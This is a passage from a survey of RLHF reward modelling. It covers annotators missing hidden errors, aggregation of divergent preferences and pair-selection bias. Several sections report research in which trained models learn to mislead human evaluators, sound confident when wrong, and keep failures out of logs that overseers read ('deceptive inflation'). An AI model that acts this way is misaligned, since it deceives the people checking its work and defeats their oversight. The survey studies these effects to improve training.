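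The incentive grows as the errors become harder to see. If annotators miss D's error 95% of the time, D beats C in 71% of comparisons. The correct answer B then leads D by only 0.08, so the policy gains almost nothing by being right.

Collecting several labels for each comparison helps against random slips, but it makes this problem worse if the developer keeps only the majority verdict. If annotators judge independently, a majority of three prefers D to C 64% of the time, and a majority of five does so 67% of the time. Asking the same person twice is no better, because someone who lacked the knowledge the first time will usually still lack it.

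### Confidence as a stand-in for checking

Annotators who cannot check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. This belongs with hidden errors, despite resembling a shortcut cue, because more attention would not help someone who has no means of checking. If confident answers are correct more often than hesitant ones, relying on confidence is better than guessing, and an instruction to ignore it would leave the annotator guessing. But a policy trained on these labels learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

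Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how an answer's confidence affects the errors people report in it. They instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid those instructions from the annotators. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 1,500 answers, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

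The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, but this does not show which caused the other, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

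Inattention does not fully explain the missed errors. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included answers to a different prompt, and annotators rated these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also missed cases where an answer misrepresented the request, which they could have caught by comparing the two texts. So they probably missed some errors because they could not see them and others because they took shortcuts. The researchers were also not independent experts, and they knew what they were testing.

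Even when annotators notice factual errors, they may give them little weight in their overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating in a separate set of 900 outputs. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

### Error rates before and after training

If reward models favor errors that annotators cannot see, people should find a policy's mistakes harder to catch after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per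 program and could run their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
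| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the first reading condition, the evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than chance.

The evaluators were as careful after the model's training as before. Readers still used the full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so readers missed many errors for lack of time. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

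In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later inspected the code and found serious faults in how the models had been trained. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy was given such a short extract that it could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

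Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model and giving both networks the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Part of the original result therefore depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

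They did not repeat the human study or test the other two conditions. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers. But in the reading task, the policy usually had to guess, and the reward model could not check its guesses, so the policy could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to see. The programming results are less affected, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running tests. However, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read.

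### When part of the work is out of sight

An AI agent may search the web, edit files and run programs while the annotator sees only a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF learns in this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume annotators form beliefs about what happened from what they can see, then choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the reward they expect given those beliefs.

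If each annotator is 70% sure that D is correct, for example, they value D at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1), or 0.4. D then beats C, which is worth 0, in 60% of comparisons. This is close to the earlier figure, but now the learned gaps add up exactly, as they do with a shortcut cue. With unlimited data, the reward model learns how good each result looks to the annotators instead of how good it is.

Lang and colleagues prove what follows when the policy with the best appearance is not a truly optimal one, and no truly optimal policy looks best. Compared with a truly optimal policy, it must show at least one of two faults:

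- Deceptive inflation means that people overestimate the policy's results by more on average, and that this policy looks better to them.
- Overjustification means that people underestimate the policy's results by less, but the results are truly worse.

In their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. If the evaluator is too trusting of a log without error messages, the agent learns to keep failures out of the log. If the evaluator is too suspicious of such a log, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants, to avoid looking idle. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

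Even a developer who knows exactly what annotators believe cannot always recover the true rewards from their choices. Suppose annotators see the same screen whether an installation succeeded or failed silently, and believe that it succeeded with probability 60%. If success is worth 1 and silent failure −1, the screen seems to be worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If success is worth −1 and silent failure 2, it seems to be worth −0.6 + 0.8, which is also 0.2. Both sets of rewards lead to the same choices, so the developer could not tell them apart with any number of these labels, yet training a policy on the second set would encourage silent failure.

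Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for whatever the evaluator's choices leave undetermined about the reward, and they give an exact condition for when there is none. The choices contain enough information to recover the true reward of every outcome, up to a constant, in one of their two main examples but not in the other.

### Expert annotators and more time

Experts miss fewer errors, and they can miss some without reversing the ranking. In the four-answer example, if they missed D's error 20% of the time instead of 70%, C would beat D in 64% of comparisons. The reward model would rank C above D correctly, though the learned gap would be 0.57 instead of 1.

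Experts are expensive, however. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of AI-written legal work from 51 lawyers. They valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement, though this was not the actual cost because some of the lawyers worked unpaid. Lambert puts the cost of an ordinary human label at a dollar or more.

Extra time helps when the evidence is on the screen and the annotator can understand it. The correct answers in the reading experiment came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. More time doesn't help when the log omits a failed step, or when a layperson has to check a proof. Expert annotation stops working when even a specialist would need more time to check an answer than the developer can pay for. Quality ratings do not show where that point is, because the raters may have missed the same faults. *Iterative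 Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) cites flaws that other researchers found in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

### Search tools and AI assistance

An annotator who lacks a fact can look it up, or ask an AI system to find and explain the fault. Giving people sources seems safer than giving them a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to check facts in cases where an AI rating model had low confidence. They tended to follow the assistant's wrong verdicts too readily when they also saw its reasoning or its confidence, but not when they saw only search results or quoted evidence.

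The same explanations helped when the assistant was right. In those cases, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together were correct 86% of the time, and this display left them least likely to reject good advice. Presenting two contrasting verdicts as a debate seemed to reduce the excessive trust.

Other studies report a similar trade-off. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations when checking claims. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations made people trust the AI more and accept more of its answers, while retrieved passages made them accept fewer and tend to reject correct ones.

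Assistance can also fail on the cases where people most need it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence and showed people the model's two leading answers. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on the 76 it had answered incorrectly, a gain that could be chance.

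People in these studies judged claims or answered questions, so the results do not show how assistance affects a reward model, but the formula gives some idea. Suppose a helper writes critiques for the annotators. In subjects where it can find D's error, the share of annotators who miss the error falls to 20%. In other subjects, its critiques wrongly reassure annotators, and the share rises to 90%. D would then beat C in 36% of comparisons in the first group of subjects and 68% in the second, so training would discourage hidden errors in the first group and encourage them in the second. A helper built from the same language model as the policy may well have the same gaps in its knowledge. Replacing the annotator with an AI judge would not remove this problem.

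### Rubrics against plain comparison

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. It can give annotators expert knowledge they lack, for example by stating the safe dose of a drug. It can also make them consider each point instead of relying on a general impression.

*JudgmentBench* tested rubrics against plain comparison on 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote the answers, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and judgement. Lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience either scored the answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

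| Measure | Rubric | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer comes out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubrics did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

The better answers were usually longer, which complicates the result. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of plain comparison's advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the higher-quality answer would win about 56% of comparisons, little better than under the rubric. This adjustment may be unfair to plain comparison, because thorough legal work often needs more words and rubric scores may also depend on length.

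The experiment did not test hidden errors directly, because the answers differed in general quality and the researchers planted no mistakes. A rubric helps with a hidden error only if its writer foresaw the error and included a way to check for it. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked errors against a list with written definitions and still missed factual errors. When answers go beyond what the rubric's writer knows, the rubric measures only the parts the writer could anticipate.

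### Modelling what annotators know

A developer can leave the labels as they are and account for each annotator's reliability when training the reward model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to do this with the Bradley–Terry model. One gives each annotator a separate rate of random label flips. The other multiplies the reward gap between the two responses by a trust parameter, which is negative for an annotator who consistently reverses their choices. Both methods estimate the annotators' reliability and the rewards together during training.

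These models suit annotators who are careless or malicious on every kind of pair. In the four-answer example, the same people always recognise C's error and usually miss D's, so a single reliability score cannot describe them. If most annotators miss D's error, the few experts who notice it will appear less reliable when reliability is estimated from agreement, because they disagree with the majority.

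A better model would account for what an annotator is likely to know about each answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a person's choices are expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

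Such a correction needs good estimates of what annotators miss. Suppose a developer observes that D beats C in 59% of comparisons, and already knows the rewards of B and C. If the developer correctly assumes that annotators miss D's error 70% of the time, the formula recovers D's true reward of −1. If the developer assumes 60% instead, the formula gives −0.47, and if 80%, it gives −3.2. The developer could estimate the rate by asking fully informed experts to check a sample of the answers, but this cannot work for errors that no expert can find.

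Lang and colleagues tried a similar correction in small simulations of their software examples, with the evaluator's beliefs known exactly. Standard RLHF missed the truly optimal policy in all four settings, while the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices did not determine the true rewards. In theory, one of the three successful settings should have had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the recovered rewards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the theory further, but measuring what real annotators believe about a complex piece of work remains difficult.

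### Using comparisons to repair example answers

Ye and colleagues propose using unreliable comparisons only to decide which training examples to replace. Before preference training, developers usually train a language model on example answers, which may contain errors. Their method, iterative label refinement, splits these examples in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts in the other half. If annotators prefer a new answer to the old one, it replaces the old one. The developer then trains a fresh model on the revised examples. Limiting replacements, usually to 15% of the examples per round, slows the spread of mistakes.

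In simulations where small language models supplied both the examples and the comparisons, DPO improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. It needed a strong drift penalty to avoid over-optimisation, but that penalty also kept it from correcting errors learned from the examples. Refinement did better in mathematics, coding and safe instruction-following. It also beat DPO in a study with people, who had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison and made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. Their comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable even at that speed, so the study did not test errors they could not detect.

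Refinement improves the examples only if annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. In the four-answer example, they would replace C with D in 59% of comparisons, and the next model would learn from answers whose errors were harder to see.

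## Different people's preferences merged into one

Careful annotators can disagree about which of two answers is better because they want different things. Someone in a hurry prefers a 50-word answer, someone new to the subject prefers 350 words, and both labels are correct. Training one score on both labels corrupts the data. In the Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a single reward and every opposing vote is due to chance, so the two people's labels become noisy measurements of one preference.

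*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not among the reward model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity. Developers can also create hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in another, and a reward model trained on both parts is not given the instruction that applied to each comparison.

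### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five each). After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes, though one pair can have several causes.

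| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
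| Errors | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree when a prompt is underspecified, because it has more than one reasonable reading. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the database software in the first person and the other imitated its command line. Annotators can also disagree about errors, because some miss a mistake and others notice it but consider it minor.

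Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence does not fully support this, because a split vote does not prove that annotators' preferences differ. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, four annotators with identical preferences would still disagree on 40% of pairs with a true gap of 2. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, but someone who picks the longer answer may want the detail or may be using length as a shortcut. The best evidence of real division is the pairs on which some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

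Annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These annotators may value the same things and still choose different answers. Asking them again will not reveal the problem, because each may apply their own reading consistently. A developer has to ask annotators how they understood the word, or test whether groups respond differently to the same item. A clearer question would resolve this kind of disagreement, but not a real difference in values.

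### When the minority cares more

In the four-answer example, A is the correct short answer and B is the correct padded one. Suppose 40% of people find padding very irritating and prefer A by 5.5 points of reward, while 60% like the extra explanation and prefer B by 2. If a point of reward matters equally to everyone, the average preference for A is 0.4 × 5.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 1 point.

People in the first group choose A 99.6% of the time and people in the second choose it 12% of the time, so A wins 47% of comparisons and the labels favour B. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.47/0.53), or −0.12. Everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and more labels would only make the estimate of −0.12 more precise.

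The logistic function causes the reversal because it flattens out, so once a preference is strong enough, making it stronger barely changes the labels. Raising a person's gap from 0 to 2 makes them 38 percentage points more likely to choose their favourite, but raising it from 2 to 5.5 adds only 12.

Training can then enlarge the error. If the starting policy produces A and B equally often, the ideal policy at a drift penalty of λ = 0.1 produces B 77% of the time. A policy trained on the average gap of 1 would almost always produce A.

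### Ranking by average win rate

When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning produces this ranking if there is enough data, annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, and the model can give each answer any score.

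*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that an answer with a higher average observed win rate must have a higher score. Training stops when the upward and downward pushes on each score balance, which happens when the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. The predicted rate always rises with the answer's score, so matching a higher observed rate requires a higher score.

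Suppose a user asks for information that some people think is dangerous, and 60% of annotators rank a full answer first, a cautious one second and a refusal last. The other 40% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. For simplicity, everyone always chooses according to their ranking.

| Answer | Wins against full | Wins against cautious | Wins against refusal | Borda count |
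|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the cautious answer about 0.3 higher than the full answer, although 60% of annotators prefer the full answer. If the developer had left refusals out of the comparisons, the full answer would have scored higher.

Favouring a compromise can be good. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's winner as an answer that no group strongly objects to, but note the classic complaint that the rule selects bland options over distinctive ones. Average welfare also isn't the only possible standard. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first.

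Borda count agrees with average welfare when people's tastes vary in the same way around each answer's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues require the deviations for each answer to be independent and to follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. Borda count and average welfare can differ when an answer matters far more to one group than to others. In their example, an AI adviser learns from students whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the students are well off and would slightly prefer other content, so the adviser learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

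They also proved that no method can always correctly rank options by average welfare from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The labels do not record how strong each preference is, and changing the training loss cannot recover that information.

A real reward model has another weakness, because it must use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator prefers the same one. This happens when a better fit to the many other comparisons outweighs the error on the unanimous one. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

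### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the outcome can be. In its model, each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, then chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula multiplies the gap between the two values by β, so a higher β means that choices follow values more closely. A training method's distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

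Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 10 and there are 100 answers, one of them special. Five per cent of people value the special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, but the special one has an average value of 0.05 and the others 0.0095. If each person contributes one comparison, a developer can hardly do better than pick an answer at random, which gives about a fifth of the best achievable average value.

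When each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. For RLHF without a drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues put the worst-case distortion between roughly β and β²/4 when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper limit to about β. At β = 10, this form of RLHF therefore achieves at least a tenth of the best average value, whereas the earlier limit guaranteed only a twenty-fifth.

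Keeping the policy close to its starting point removes that guarantee, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In a case Gölz and colleagues construct, annotators mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the starting policy almost never produces. The scores of a and b therefore depend mainly on how often each beats c. Because a tiny minority loves b, it beats c slightly more often than a does, even though nearly everyone else prefers a to b. The policy cannot move far enough to produce c often, so training shifts it toward b rather than a.

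These results describe worst-case populations, so they do not estimate what real users lose. The exponential case also depends on annotators comparing very different answers from those the policy generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it can occur when the compared answers match the policy's, as they do when developers collect labels on their own model's answers.

### Indifference and division look the same

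A learned gap near zero can describe very different populations.

| Population | Labels choosing A | Learned gap | Average true gap | Same person gives the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half prefer A by 4, half prefer B by 4 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 20% prefer A by 5, 80% prefer B by 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.6 | 62% |

In the first population, it does not matter which answer the policy gives. In the second, a policy that always gives the same answer serves half the people badly, so it would do better to ask what the user wants. In the third, A is better on average. A single score cannot distinguish these cases because the labels have the same distribution in all three.

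One possible remedy is to collect two comparisons from each person and record which annotator gave each label. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot separate indifference from an even split between strong preferences, but two can reveal the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. The result would be less accurate if people changed their minds or remembered their first answer.

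Asking people to choose among three answers also helps distinguish disagreement from random choice. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) describes a population in which half rank three options a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if people ranked the options at random. But when asked for their favourite of the three, nobody in this population picks b, whereas a third would if they ranked at random.

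Reward models often fail to detect disagreement among annotators even when the labels record it. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 8 billion parameters on each dataset and found that they predicted similar gaps between the two answers whether annotators had agreed or disagreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority verdict made the MultiPref model less confident overall, lowering its predicted chance for the preferred answer on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, but it still did not distinguish the pairs on which annotators disagreed. This is likely because the network learns how much people like a feature on average and cannot predict from the text when they will disagree about it.

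An AI judge had the same problem, naming a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. A developer who replaces human annotators with such a judge still gets labels that reflect one side of the disagreement.

### Majority votes and discarded pairs

Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. This makes sense if the annotators want the same thing and the minority has made a mistake, but on a contested pair it hides the minority's preference. In the example of A and B, with five annotators per pair, the majority chooses B 56% of the time, and the learned gap almost doubles, from −0.12 to −0.23.

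Majority labels also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the refusal example, the full answer now comes first because 60% prefer it, and the objections of the other 40% have no effect.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. On RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref was more accurate with majority labels (75.9% against 71.7%), while one trained on HelpSteer3 was more accurate with soft labels (79.4% against 77.7%). RewardBench counts one answer in each pair as correct, so it does not measure whether a model has learned to ignore a minority.

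Soft labels have drawbacks too. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels improved the match with annotators on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. The classifiers also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

A developer can avoid taking sides in the training data by dropping the pairs that divide annotators. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement. But the reward model still has to score answers on the missing subjects, which it will do by extrapolating from pairs people agreed on. The filter also removes many ordinary pairs whose answers are close in quality. If a developer keeps only pairs on which four independent annotators agree, the odds in favour of the better answer are raised to the fourth power, so the learned gap is four times too large.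 The same filter would turn a gap of −0.12 into −0.48, which still favours the wrong answer.

### A distribution of scores

Another response is to have the reward model predict how widely people's valuations of an answer vary. In the simplest version, it outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer, and assumes that valuations follow a normal distribution. If people value the two answers independently, the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

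Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A divisive answer has a large s, so it can lose fairly often even when its mean is well ahead.

Zhang and colleagues trained a version of this on all of the individual labels, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. They used AUROC to measure how well it identified divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a divided pair as more divided than one on which people agreed, so chance is 0.5. Their model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Its pairwise accuracy was about the same as that of the ordinary models. A developer who used it to find divided pairs would still make many mistakes.

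Comparisons alone give little information about the spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When two answers have equal means, the formula gives 50% for any spread, so an even split gives no information about how much people's preferences vary.

Fang and colleagues solve this with anchors, which are two extra yes-or-no labels for individual answers. One records whether the answer meets a low standard of quality, and the other whether it meets a high one. Suppose the standards are set at −1 and 1. If 84% of people say an answer meets the low standard and 16% say it meets the high one, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares for a second answer are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so the second answer is equally good on average but more divisive.

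Adding anchors to a mean-and-spread model trained on MultiPref raised its RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so part of the gain may come from those systems' knowledge. On PPE-P, a test built from human choices, the version with anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% scored by an ordinary single-score model trained on soft labels. Anchors from people would better test whether the method represents human disagreement.

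A mean and a spread can still misdescribe a population split into two opposing groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' scores often form clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering around a middle value. The paper's model can predict distributions with several peaks, and did so more often on examples where people disagreed more.

The developer also has to decide how to use the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked each answer by the value that only 1% of its predicted valuations fall below. They tested this cautious rule on HH-RLHF with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed labels ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted a distribution and used the cautious rule did so for 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

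The rule worked because the labels conflicted on answers that complied with harmful requests, and a low score for harm was a good reason to avoid an answer. On questions of taste, the same rule would give the unhappiest people nearly a veto. For example, it would steer the policy away from an unusual poem that most readers love and a few hate.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

If the developer knows who gave each label, it can train a separate reward model for each group. In the example of A and B, one model would learn to score A 5.5 points above B, and the other would learn to score B 2 points above A. The developer could then give each user the answer their group prefers, or weight the groups and find that A scores higher on average.

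Dividing annotators into groups also leaves less data for each group. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so separate models for ten groups might need 20,000 before any of their scores were useful. Demographic groups may also predict preferences poorly, because people of the same age and nationality can disagree about how long an answer should be. Some methods therefore infer groups from patterns in the labels, or describe each user as a mixture of a few shared reward functions.

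Averaging the groups' scores also assumes that they are on the same scale, and the average of 1 in the example is meaningful only if they are. Reward gaps measure how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. A group of careful annotators could have a gap of 5.5 because they rarely make mistakes, while a hurried group to whom the choice matters just as much has a gap of 2.

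*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids group labels. It trains a small set of reward functions so that, on each pair, the share of functions favouring an answer matches the share of annotators who chose it. Each function can then guide its own policy. This preserves minority views that recur across many pairs, but it treats every split vote as disagreement. If all annotators were indifferent and chose at random, half of the functions would favour each answer, just as they would if annotators were evenly divided in their preferences. The shares also don't show how strongly annotators prefer either answer.

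Personal rewards take the idea furthest, but they depend on each person having stable preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue developers should check first. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

### Comparing answers without scoring them

A general preference model takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that people prefer the first, without scoring either answer separately. It can represent majorities that no set of scores can. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

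Without scores, the developer needs another training target. Nash learning from human feedback trains toward a policy whose answers win at least half the time on average against any rival policy's. In the cycle example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's distortion is at most about β/2, the best possible guarantee, and that this still holds when the policy must stay close to its starting point.

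That guarantee doesn't make Nash learning the right choice for every population. It uses the same win rates as ordinary training, so without a drift penalty it would always give B in the example where 53% of labels favour B and A is better on average. It would also always give the full answer in the example with refusals, because that answer beats both of the others. Comparisons also take more computation. To choose among 64 candidates, a reward model computes 64 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons.

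It is also unclear whose preference the predicted probability describes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg note in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) that people can read it as the chance that a random annotator prefers the first answer, but argue that it should express one decision maker's uncertainty about which answer to prefer. On their reading, someone still has to decide how much each annotator's view should count.

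### The case for one reward

For many tasks, people agree on what makes a response good. Almost everyone wants code that runs and the correct dose of a medicine, so when annotators disagree about these, it is more likely that some of them slipped or missed an error than that their values differ. Fitting a separate reward function to the labels of those who missed the error would teach it their mistake.

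A single score is also easier to test, and it can apply the same rule to every user, which matters most for refusals. If each user had their own reward model, someone seeking dangerous help could train it to favour compliance, and someone with a mistaken belief could train it to favour answers that agree with them.

Ordinary comparisons also limit the influence of people who exaggerate. If the developer averaged how strongly annotators said they preferred one response over another, an annotator could gain influence by claiming a gap of 100 instead of 5. In a comparison, both gaps produce almost the same label. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though it would have helped the low-income students in their example.

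This protection is incomplete, because Borda count also rewards misreporting preferences. In the example with refusals, the 60% who want the full answer could falsely claim to prefer a refusal to the cautious answer. The cautious answer's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and the full answer would come first. This takes many annotators acting together, so it is a greater risk where the public supplies the labels than where a developer hires and supervises annotators.

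A developer can keep one reward model and still reduce contested pairs by adding the missing context to its input. If the prompt includes a request for a brief reply, the people who disagreed about A and B may well agree. For an underspecified request, the developer can reward a clarifying question, although current evaluations may discourage this. In a public benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six cases in which a model asked for clarification, and the benchmark's AI judge marked the model down for asking in five.

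Even with full context, annotators will still disagree about some requests, such as one for help designing a video game about overthrowing the US government. A single reward model can apply only one policy to that request. The developer can choose the policy openly and write it into the annotators' instructions, or let it depend on who happened to label the data.

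## Which answers are put side by side

A reward model can still be wrong when every annotator is careful, honest and well informed and they all want the same thing, because it learns only from the pairs they see. Pair-selection bias is a choice of prompts and answers that leaves some of the needed reward gaps unlearned or confounded. A gap is unlearned if no comparison gives evidence about it. It is confounded if two features always change together in the compared answers, so we cannot tell from the labels which one people cared about.

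In the four-answer example, suppose the reward model scores an answer by adding one weight if it is correct and another if it is long, and the true weights are 2 and −1. If annotators only compare B (correct but padded) with C (wrong and short), their choices determine only the sum of the two weights, because B is both correct and longer. B wins 73% of the time, which implies a sum of 1. Weights of 1 and 0, or −3 and 4, therefore fit these labels as well as the true weights do.

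If the weights start at zero, or training penalises large ones, the reward model ends up with the smallest weights that fit the data, which are 0.5 and 0.5.

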